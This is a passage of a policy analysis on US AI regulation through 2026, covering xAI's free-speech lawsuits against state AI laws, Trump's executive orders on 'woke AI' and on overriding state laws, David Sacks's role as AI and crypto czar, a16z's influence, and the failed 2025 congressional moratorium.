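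A lawsuit over sexual images could have tested more directly whether regulating AI developers is censorship. On 27 July 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Minnesota over its ban on "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic nudity to someone's picture. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. The court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and xAI appealed in September, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Because of the delay, the judge did not have to decide whether the ban covers too much speech. In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), Mike Masnick, a critic of Musk, thinks it does.

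### Pressure from officials

The complaint about private pressure has firm legal support. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pushed insurers and banks to drop it, which closely resembles the debanking complaint. Such pressure is hard to prove, though. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court rejected a suit over the Biden administration's contacts with social media companies because the plaintiffs had not adequately shown that those contacts led to restrictions on their posts.

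On 13 March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 companies, including Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not xAI. He was seeking evidence of what *Letters*, the committee's list of its correspondence, calls "Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure" involving AI.

The committee doesn't appear to have published anything that the companies produced in response. Its list runs to July 2026 and contains no follow-up on the subject. The list is incomplete, since it omits a subpoena that Jordan sent to OpenAI in November 2025, but that subpoena was about foreign governments' rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). In March 2026, the committee announced that technology companies had handed over thousands of documents (House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats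 Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026)). Those documents came from the separate inquiry into foreign censorship and included communications with the European Commission, so they can't show what Biden's officials asked of AI developers.

Jordan's own methods also attracted criticism. As a committee chairman with subpoena power, he can pressure companies too. According to Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025), he celebrated a letter in which Google gave in to his pressure while declaring that companies should not give in to government pressure.

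Some Republicans use the censorship complaint as a reason not to regulate AI at all. In a document accusing the federal cybersecurity agency of censoring social media, the Senate Commerce Committee advised legislators considering new AI agencies to remember what had happened to the cybersecurity agency. Like the lesson drawn from debanking, this warning applies mainly to an agency that could block a model's release. A narrower remedy would be to punish the abuse itself. Harriet Hageman, a Republican congresswoman, proposed something like this in June 2026 with a bill to let citizens sue federal employees who use AI to violate their First Amendment rights (*Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, 2026).

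That same month Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, and his administration imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) calls this an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight. Critics of private pressure describe this situation, in which a government that has just shown it can shut a product down makes a "voluntary" request, but Jordan's list contains no letter about it.

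### Bias rules and the order against "woke AI"

Colorado's first AI law, whose impact assessments a16z disliked, required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, calling the law an attempt to build the state's own opinions into "the very fabric of AI systems", as quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026). JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI's complaint describes building a model as an "expressive act". In the complaint, xAI also says the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. xAI cites *303 Creative v. Elenis*, in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. It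 also cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Court treated a social media platform's choices about its feed as expression.

The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, but it argued on equal protection grounds. It objected that Colorado made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

xAI's speech argument would be persuasive if the state told its chatbot Grok how to answer questions about race. But Colorado's law was mainly about decisions on things like jobs, loans and housing. A bank that rejects a loan applicant is communicating with them, and courts have nevertheless long treated discrimination in lending as conduct that the state may forbid. The suit's best point concerns a developer of a general-purpose model, which might have to alter the whole model to satisfy a rule about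 a few of its uses.

Colorado replaced the law on 14 May 2026, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the lawsuit was continuing in early October and enforcement was suspended. No ruling on xAI's speech claims is known. In July, a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still singled out the repealed law, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

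By then, Trump had issued his own rule about ideology in AI. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which he signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires that models not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that developers not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

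An obvious objection is that the order itself expresses a government preference about speech. It lists ideas it treats as distortions, including "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", but no comparable ideas from the right. It also leaves officials to judge which answers are truthful. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* contrasts the order with Biden's, which had warned that AI could deepen discrimination. FIRE, which opposes government control of AI output under either party, says engineers shouldn't have to "reshape their models to fit every new political climate".

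The administration's best defence is that the government is a customer, whereas Colorado's law applied to private business. The government may decide what software its employees use, and the order states that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Vendors can also meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

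But this defence has limits, because most developers train one main model and adapt it for all their customers, so a company that changes its model to keep federal contracts may also change what the public gets. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government can't use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the funded programme, and a developer could try to extend that ruling to these contracts. Trump also sounded like more than an ordinary customer at the signing, where he encouraged "all American companies" to join in rejecting "poisonous Marxism", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

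### Compelled disclosure

Freedom of speech includes a right not to speak. This is the part of First Amendment law most relevant to AI safety rules, because the milder rules mostly require developers to publish information. Courts give the state more leeway to require commercial disclosures. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. Judges disagree about how far this rule extends beyond advertising.

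In two 2024 cases, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, limited what the state can make companies report. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that companies write reports on whether their websites might expose children to harmful content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. In both cases, the judges thought the state was demanding opinions on contested subjects, and they applied strict scrutiny.

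xAI is now testing these limits on AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train their models. xAI argued that the law was too vague for anyone to follow, and that, as applied to xAI, it compelled speech and took trade secrets without compensation. In Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, the lawyer Bahrad Sokhansanj calls the statute modest on its face but considers the suit worth following as a preview of constitutional arguments.

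In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013. MLex (2026) reports that he thought xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he also faulted the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting the law. It argued that accurate information about commercial products helps users and that courts should apply only relaxed review to laws requiring its disclosure. The institute listed the briefing as still under way.

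### The claims applied to a safety plan

California's SB 53 shows how much of the censorship argument applies to an AI safety law. It requires large developers to have a safety plan that covers catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage in one incident. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A developer could challenge these duties, and the duty to report incidents, as censorship.

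The encryption cases would hardly help this developer. Bernstein needed a licence before he could publish his program, but the developer can release its code and weights without permission, and no official has to approve the plan.

The censorship argument would be slightly stronger if it were based on the model's output. SB 53 doesn't specify what a model may say, but the attorney general can penalise a developer for breaking its own plan. If a developer promises in its plan that the model will refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen, the state could end up enforcing that refusal. However, the developer wrote the promise and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

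The complaint about imposed ideology does not apply here, since the law concerns deaths and damage, not views about race or politics. It would become relevant if legislators later added misinformation or bias to the list of catastrophic risks, the kind of expansion opponents of AI rules often predict.

Private pressure from officials is a more realistic worry. A published plan leaves little room for it, because everyone can see what the developer has promised. But the state can keep incident reports confidential, and an official who receives one has an opportunity to ask for changes that the law doesn't require. A developer could sue under *Vullo* if the request became a threat. The legislature could also require the agency to record such requests, which would deal with the problem while keeping the reports.

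The compelled-speech argument is the only one with a real chance. Of the disclosures SB 53 requires, incident reports are the easiest to defend, because businesses routinely tell regulators about accidents and the reports are mostly factual. The plan is also factual, since it describes what the company does. The risk summaries are more vulnerable, because how likely a model is to help cause a catastrophe is a controversial matter of opinion. A developer could compare them to the reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. California would answer that those reports were about lawful content that children might see, while SB 53 is about physical harm and financial loss, and that a developer who considers the danger negligible is free to write that.

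California would probably win, at least on the plan and the incident reports. Several large developers published safety plans before any law required them, so those developers would struggle to show that writing one is an undue burden. Bernal's ruling suggests that judges will want specific evidence. A ruling that the state can't make companies describe their risks would also threaten securities law, which requires public companies to do so every year. The same reasoning would not protect a law that required approval before release, and the encryption cases would matter much more to a challenge against such a law.

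### Lawyers and groups in both fights

Few lawyers or organisations were prominent in both the crypto and the AI speech cases. EFF links the encryption cases to the crypto cases because it represented both Bernstein and Green. Coinbase paid for *Van Loon*, and Coin Center, the crypto advocacy group, brought its own suit over the Tornado Cash sanctions, but neither was a party to the AI cases described here. Blavin, Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, and FIRE, which filed a brief in the Garcia case, had no prominent part in the Tornado Cash litigation.

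The arguments also draw on recent disputes over social media. Jordan's inquiry and Hageman's bill grew out of Republican complaints about social media moderation, and *Moody*, which xAI relies on, concerned social media laws in Florida and Texas. Andreessen's story about officials who wanted to restrict mathematics is closer to the encryption cases, but he told it on podcasts, not in court. So far, the idea that code is speech has been more useful to crypto investors for talking about AI than to AI companies as a legal defence.

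## One White House adviser for AI and crypto

On 5 December 2024, a month after winning the election, Donald Trump named the venture capitalist David Sacks his "AI and crypto czar" (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). No earlier president had created such a post. The two technologies have little in common, but many of the same people had invested in both and blamed the Biden administration for their troubles with each. Sacks's time in the post is therefore good evidence of how far crypto's allies could use access to a president to shape AI policy.

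### Sacks and the people around him

Sacks was an early executive at PayPal, co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and hosted a fundraiser for Trump in June 2024. He joined the White House as a special government employee, a status for temporary work of no more than 130 days in a 12-month period, according to DL News' *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down*. The status allowed him to keep his job at Craft.

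After his appointment, Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). Federal law forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. White House lawyers gave Sacks a waiver for crypto in March 2025 and another for AI that June. In November the New York Times reported that he still had stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said that he had no conflict of interest and that the job had cost him money.

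The crypto sales support her, since Sacks gave up any profit on those assets from the friendlier rules he was about to promote. The AI stakes are harder to defend, because almost any AI startup gains from a policy of few rules, and he could benefit without favouring a particular company. But people with no such stakes recommended the same policy, so this doesn't show that his investments determined his views.

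His senior AI aide, Sriram Krishnan, had been a partner at a16z, where he ran a London office the firm opened in 2023 mainly for crypto. Krishnan helped shape the administration's AI action plan of July 2025. He left at the end of June 2026 to start an outside institution for AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). Scott Kupor, a longtime managing partner at a16z, became director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. But other important officials had no background in crypto. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from the AI company Scale AI, and Dean Ball, who helped draft the action plan, came from the Mercatus Center.

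Sacks left on 26 March 2026, when he told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended, Reuters reported. He had not served his 130 days consecutively, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which cannot make policy. Its members include Marc Andreessen and Fred Ehrsam, a co-founder of Coinbase.

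Nobody took over the joint AI and crypto post. The newsletter Wyde reported in March that the White House would not replace Sacks and that Patrick Witt, who ran its crypto council, would stay. Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, coordinated AI policy for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the new AI czar.

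### Clear rules for crypto and few for AI

In November 2025 Sacks discussed crypto and AI with Andreessen and Ben Horowitz on their firm's podcast. The topic list for the episode, a16z crypto's *Trump's Tech Czar on Crypto, AI, and American Innovation*, goes from "The Crypto Crackdown and Debanking Years" straight to "AI Regulatory Capture and Gatekeeping", and then to permissionless innovation. The hosts evidently regarded these as parts of one story. Yet Sacks wanted as few rules as possible for AI, whereas he supported the GENIUS Act on stablecoins and the Clarity Act because he wanted clear federal rules for crypto.

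These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the two industries started from different legal situations. The SEC said that securities law already covered most tokens, so a crypto exchange risked a lawsuit until Congress gave it a lawful way to operate. AI developers could already build and release models without permission, and most new laws would only have added requirements. Sacks wanted companies in both industries to be free to operate, which in crypto required a statute. He didn't apply the principle of clear rules to AI, since a developer covered by California's SB 53 can find out fairly easily what the law requires.

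Sacks was arguably more consistent when he complained about the number of state laws. A startup subject to fifty AI laws might find its duties as confusing as token issuers found theirs under Gary Gensler. A single federal standard would help, and several large AI developers have said they would prefer one. But if the federal government blocks state laws before Congress writes that standard, companies will have fewer rules to follow, but their duties won't be any clearer.

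### The capture charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about being both hopeful about AI and afraid of it. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a week later. He said startups were among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, spared smaller developers, and said the company preferred a federal standard to a collection of state laws.

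Amodei's argument was stronger on SB 53. A company trying to capture its regulator would be expected to support rules that burden its rivals more than itself. SB 53 may have done this to some extent, because Anthropic already published a safety plan and some competitors had done less. But the law's heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers, so it could hurt rivals like Meta but not startups. Sacks's charge would be much stronger against a licensing law, which could keep newcomers out. Even if Anthropic stood to gain from such a law, that wouldn't show that the danger was imaginary. Likewise, Sacks had investments that stood to gain from weaker rules, but his arguments still need an answer.

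The charge soon appeared in a draft executive order against state AI laws, leaked in November. The draft attributed the laws to "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025). The wording is so close to Sacks's post that he, or someone who had read it, probably wrote the passage. The final order left the passage out.

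### The December 2025 order

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. Published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it describes "50 different regulatory regimes" as especially hard on startups and claims that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination may force models to give false answers. A president can't override state laws on his own authority, so Trump told federal agencies to challenge them in court, list the objectionable ones, attach conditions to grants and plan federal standards. Officials had to consult the "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto" on all four, though the order doesn't mention crypto outside that title.

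a16z had campaigned for federal action against state AI laws. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, an article for the Midas Project, a group very critical of the firm, says that a16z "successfully pushed for" the order. There is some documentary support for this, because one of the order's main legal arguments, about interstate commerce, closely resembles one that a16z had published in September. That argument came out of the firm's work on AI, however, and owed nothing in particular to crypto.

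Many Republicans objected. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said before the signing that an executive order could not preempt state legislation. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Senator Josh Hawley and the broadcaster Steve Bannon also opposed the effort to stop states from regulating AI. They thought the federal government was taking power from the states to benefit large technology companies, and they worried about chatbots' effects on children.

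Their objections may have influenced the final version. The order required Sacks and Kratsios to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. Bullock notes that the leaked draft had no such exception, and that the exception doesn't cover the order's lawsuits or funding conditions. The final version also dropped the draft's criticism of SB 53 and its dismissal of catastrophic risk as speculation. Bullock thought this made an attack on SB 53 "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain".

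### What the order has achieved

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. One ground it suggested was that these laws burden trade between states too heavily. The Constitution gives Congress power over that trade, and courts have inferred that states may not burden it too much. People who make this argument against state AI laws rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court said that a state law fails if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. a16z argued that some AI safety bills would impose large costs for little safety.

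Bullock doubts that this would succeed against the best-known AI laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court largely limited the doctrine to laws that favour a state's own businesses, and California's AI law treats developers from Texas and San Francisco alike. *Pike* was about where growers packed their cantaloupes, and the Court noted that the rule in question was not a safety law. Judges usually let legislators decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

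So far the Justice Department has mainly supported lawsuits that xAI had already started. It moved to join the Colorado case, then filed a statement in August 2026 supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification". Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department cited the December order and complained that the ban would cover a fake picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The court let the ban stand.

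The child safety exception applied only to the proposed bill, so the department could still oppose a law against AI-generated sexualised images in its Minnesota filing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 3 million such images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of them of children. Neither of the department's filings concerned a frontier safety law.

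The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Other parts of the order depend on that list. For example, the Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of the list's publication. The order separately required the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that makes models alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The same complaint was behind Trump's earlier order on "woke AI", but this time it is directed at the states.

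Bullock considers the funding conditions the most serious threat to the states. Congress created a $42.45 billion broadband programme in 2021, and he cites an estimate that more than $21 billion of it will be left after states have paid for their networks. The order required Commerce to withhold this money from states with laws on the list, as far as federal law allowed. Agencies also had to consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.

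The order's broadband threat put the most pressure on Republican states, even though California had the most important AI safety law. Bullock quotes the conservative analysts Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who wrote during an earlier fight over the same money that small conservative states with large rural populations need it, while California and New York can afford to refuse it.

It has also been very slow. In June 2026 Arielle Roth, who runs the programme, promised guidance "this summer" on about $20 billion that was still on hold (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). State officials had mixed feelings about a policy notice issued around the start of September, and further guidance was not coming soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). By the end of September Commerce had repeatedly missed its own deadlines, and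 senators of both parties were demanding answers (Roll Call, *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds*, 2026). States still didn't know how they could use all the money (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). No state is known to have lost any of it because of an AI law. The uncertainty may have discouraged some legislators from proposing AI bills, but that would be hard to detect.

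### The administration's change of course in 2026

While these attacks on state regulation were stalling, the administration began to control AI developers itself. In June it imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's most capable models offline, and it asked OpenAI to delay a release. South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported that Trump was also considering whether the government should acquire stakes in AI companies. Partial government ownership of companies is strongly at odds with libertarian policy.

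By September several technology leaders were warning publicly about the pace of AI development, but Trump mostly dismissed their warnings. When he said he would appoint a new AI czar, *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems* (Gold, 2026) described the plan as an attempt to smooth over the industry's bad publicity. On 29 September AI executives met Trump at the White House, and he said afterwards that leaders of several companies had signed a voluntary accord. The accord includes internal and external reviews of their work, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). In remarks published the same day, Attorney General Todd Blanche rejected new AI laws, saying "We don't need it" (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*).

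Some officials argue that securities law makes the accord stricter than it looks. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Kupor and others believe outside audits and direct reports to company boards have legal consequences that rival those of government oversight. Their reasoning seems to be that directors who have read an alarming audit can't safely ignore it or mislead investors about it.

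This argument is strange coming from a former partner of a firm that fought the SEC. Under the accord, a developer would learn its duties to the public only when someone sued over what it had told investors, which is close to the regulation by enforcement that Coinbase complained about. Securities law is also meant to protect investors, so if a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital would have no claim under it. A company that described the danger honestly to its shareholders could still release the model.

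Clayton, appointed on 4 October, also has a connection to that fight. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, when its enforcement actions over tokens began. Trump, who prefers to call AI "super intelligence", put him in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Kupor among its members, along with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Clayton calls AI a national security issue but opposes pausing its development.

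The group has 120 days to do its work, and the administration is divided over regulation. Curi reports that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent encouraged some oversight, including voluntary reviews of new models, which the Commerce Department has carried out for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Michael were more worried that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor, who co-chairs the group, told Curi that the worst mistake would be to base regulation on "a static set of knowledge".

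In September, Sacks told AI leaders who wanted to slow down to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". NPR describes him as backing a slowdown, which seems to contradict Curi's account. But he could consistently tell companies to slow down if they want to and oppose any law forcing them to.

In November the Justice Department created another AI task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). a16z has always said the government should punish misuse. The department still has instructions to sue states that go further than that.

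### How far access went

Andreessen and Horowitz had reason to think they had settled AI policy with Trump in advance. In their 2024 podcast, which Masnick quotes, Andreessen said they had "confirmed" it with him over dinner. He then read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's AI order and support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Trump did repeal the order, but the platform didn't cover what he would do if a new model frightened his own officials. Horowitz recalled Trump telling them that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win. Horowitz himself said the government should regulate "when things start happening that do need regulation". By 2026 officials had seen what Anthropic's Mythos could do to computer systems, and some of them thought regulation was now needed.

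The two investors' access to the president brought them policy, mainly where he could act alone, though Masnick may be right that they cared more about access than policy. The president could revoke an order, appoint their former colleagues and tell the Justice Department to oppose state laws, but he couldn't make judges accept a weak constitutional argument. He also still listened to Bessent and Wiles when they wanted more oversight.

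It didn't protect a16z from the Justice Department either. In August 2026 Bloomberg revealed that the department had been investigating for nearly a year whether the firm's partners improperly sat on the boards of competing companies. Horowitz is a director of Databricks and his partner Martin Casado is a director of Fivetran, and both companies sell software for handling large amounts of data (Stan, 2026, *The DOJ is investigating Andreessen Horowitz over competing board seats*). Under the Clayton Act of 1914, an antitrust law, "no person" may be a director of two competing corporations at once. Since Horowitz and Casado are different people, the government would probably have to argue that a16z itself is the "person" and that the two men represent it.

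The inquiry probably began in autumn 2025, when a16z's influence over AI policy was near its height, so it can't be a sign that the firm later fell out of favour. The department has also cleared Fivetran's purchase of another company whose board Casado sat on, and it may end the board inquiry without taking action.

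## Bills in Congress to override state AI laws

Trump's December 2025 order could threaten states that regulated AI, but only Congress can override their laws. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can displace state rules on most subjects within its powers. Lawyers call this preemption. A federal statute can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Congress can also stop states from regulating a subject without writing rules of its own. The AI industry's allies tried this approach first, and it failed badly in 2025. The main proposals of 2026 combine preemption with audits of large developers or a government power to block a model, which comes close to what a16z calls licensing.

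### The patchwork argument

Opponents of state AI laws call them a patchwork, meaning fifty sets of rules for products that developers sell nationwide. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) counts more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025 and over 1,500 by March 2026. Most bills never pass. In a16z's 2026 podcast *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, Matt Perault says about 200 were enacted in 2025, and Collin McCune concedes that some state AI laws have little effect on startups.

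The firm's best evidence is Perault's story about a startup it had invested in. He says a16z warned the startup about a bill in a large state that would have essentially put it out of business, and the startup hadn't been following the bill at all. He doesn't name the company or the bill, but the problem is believable, since a business with five employees and no lawyer may not learn of a bad proposal in time to object. Some proposals are also very bad. By Perault's account, the first draft of a Tennessee bill made it a class A felony, among the state's most serious crimes, to use AI for work requiring a licence, such as practising law or medicine. The bill later improved.

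This argument is much weaker against AI safety laws. SB 53's heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers, which can afford to keep track of several state legislatures at once.

McCune compares AI with finance, where he says nobody would abolish the SEC, the CFTC and the bank regulators and let California set the rules for everyone. The comparison is surprising because his firm spent years fighting the SEC. Congress displaced part of the states' securities law only after it had built a federal system of rules and enforcement, and states still prosecute securities fraud. Finance is therefore a good precedent for a federal AI statute, but not for suspending state laws without one, which the firm has also asked for.

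a16z also argues that some state AI laws are unconstitutional even if Congress does nothing. It relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, the limit on state interference with interstate trade that the December order also invoked. Ramaswamy and Perault find three rules in it. States may not favour their own businesses, but they agree that AI laws rarely do this. States may not regulate conduct beyond their borders, though courts haven't settled how far this rule goes. The third rule is the *Pike* test's ban on clearly excessive burdens.

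Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge that judges are poorly equipped to apply *Pike*. They point out that nobody knows whether $3 of costs for every $1 of benefits would be clearly excessive, or how to weigh disrupted trade against better cybersecurity. They want states to attach estimates of costs, benefits and alternatives to every AI bill, federal economists to analyse laws that officials consider burdensome, and companies to report their compliance costs anonymously. They accept that better evidence would lead courts to uphold some laws and strike down others.

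A review every six or twelve months is sensible for a law on chatbots or hiring software, whose effects should become visible within a year or two. It would be a poor measure of a frontier safety law's main benefit, which is a lower chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Until the evidence improves, the lack of it will mostly help the states, because whoever challenges a law under *Pike* has to prove that its burden is excessive.

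State legislators often say they have to act because Congress hasn't. Perault answers that Congress's inaction doesn't give a state any more power than the Constitution allows. He also asks Democrats how they would feel if Texas and Florida, rather than California and New York, were setting national policy. These are fair points, but a state keeps its power to protect its residents while it waits for Congress.

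The legislators could also reply that a16z doesn't want Congress to enact the same protections nationally. The firm objects to what many of the state rules require, as well as to having fifty sets of them. In April 2025 it called mandatory AI disclosures unconstitutional and uniquely harmful to startups, according to Axios' *Little tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025). When McCune said in the 2026 podcast that Democrats wanted something like SB 53 in a federal bill, Perault replied that this was among the things "we would strongly oppose".

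### The moratorium of 2025

House Republicans wrote the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill, in May 2025. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The text exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, laws that carried criminal penalties, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. A state could therefore have kept prosecuting people who used a chatbot for fraud, but it could not have enforced a statute like SB 53, which applies specifically to AI developers. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known it contained the moratorium.

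The Senate had to change the text because Republicans were using budget reconciliation. This procedure lets a simple majority pass a bill that would otherwise need 60 votes to end debate, but every provision has to be mainly about federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws didn't qualify, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, turned it into a funding condition. The bill would add $500 million to the federal broadband programme, and states that took the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the wording also put the programme's original funding at risk. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on which provisions qualify, let the condition stay but asked Cruz to make clear that it covered only the new money.

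Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, still objected. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had worked for years on child safety online. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exemptions covered only laws that didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said companies would use this phrase to challenge the laws the exemptions were meant to protect. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and proposed removing the moratorium. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, opposed.

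The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once he knew it would lose, and other supporters had no reason to defend an unpopular measure in a vote they could not win. If all the Democrats wanted to remove it, they needed only four Republicans to join them.

McCune explained the moratorium's failure on the a16z podcast that September. He said reconciliation had made the bill partisan, so no Democrat would vote for it and a couple of Republicans could defeat the moratorium. He also said the "doomer crowd or the safety crowd" had used influence built up over a decade and recruited other industries. But he mostly blamed his own side, because the people who wanted a moratorium or some form of preemption "were just not organized". He said they had since worked on explaining the policy better, getting companies of all sizes to agree on a position,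 and building a political operation, which included a16z's donation to the super PAC Leading the Future.

But the supporters had powerful allies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, which evidently dates from the last days of the fight, includes a16z, Google, Meta, David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It also includes the Cato Institute, the American Enterprise Institute, the Abundance Institute, Americans for Prosperity and the Meat Institute. Coinbase, the Blockchain Association and the Crypto Council for Innovation are not on the list. a16z and the free-market groups had fought in both campaigns, but the crypto companies apparently stayed out of this one.

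The opponents' simpler explanation is that Congress was offering the public nothing in exchange for the laws it would suspend. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress opposing the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked for the provision's removal. Blackburn said that Congress couldn't block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed protections of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. This explains the Republican defections better than McCune's account does, because many of those governors and attorneys general had no connection to AI safety groups but had laws they wanted to keep enforcing.

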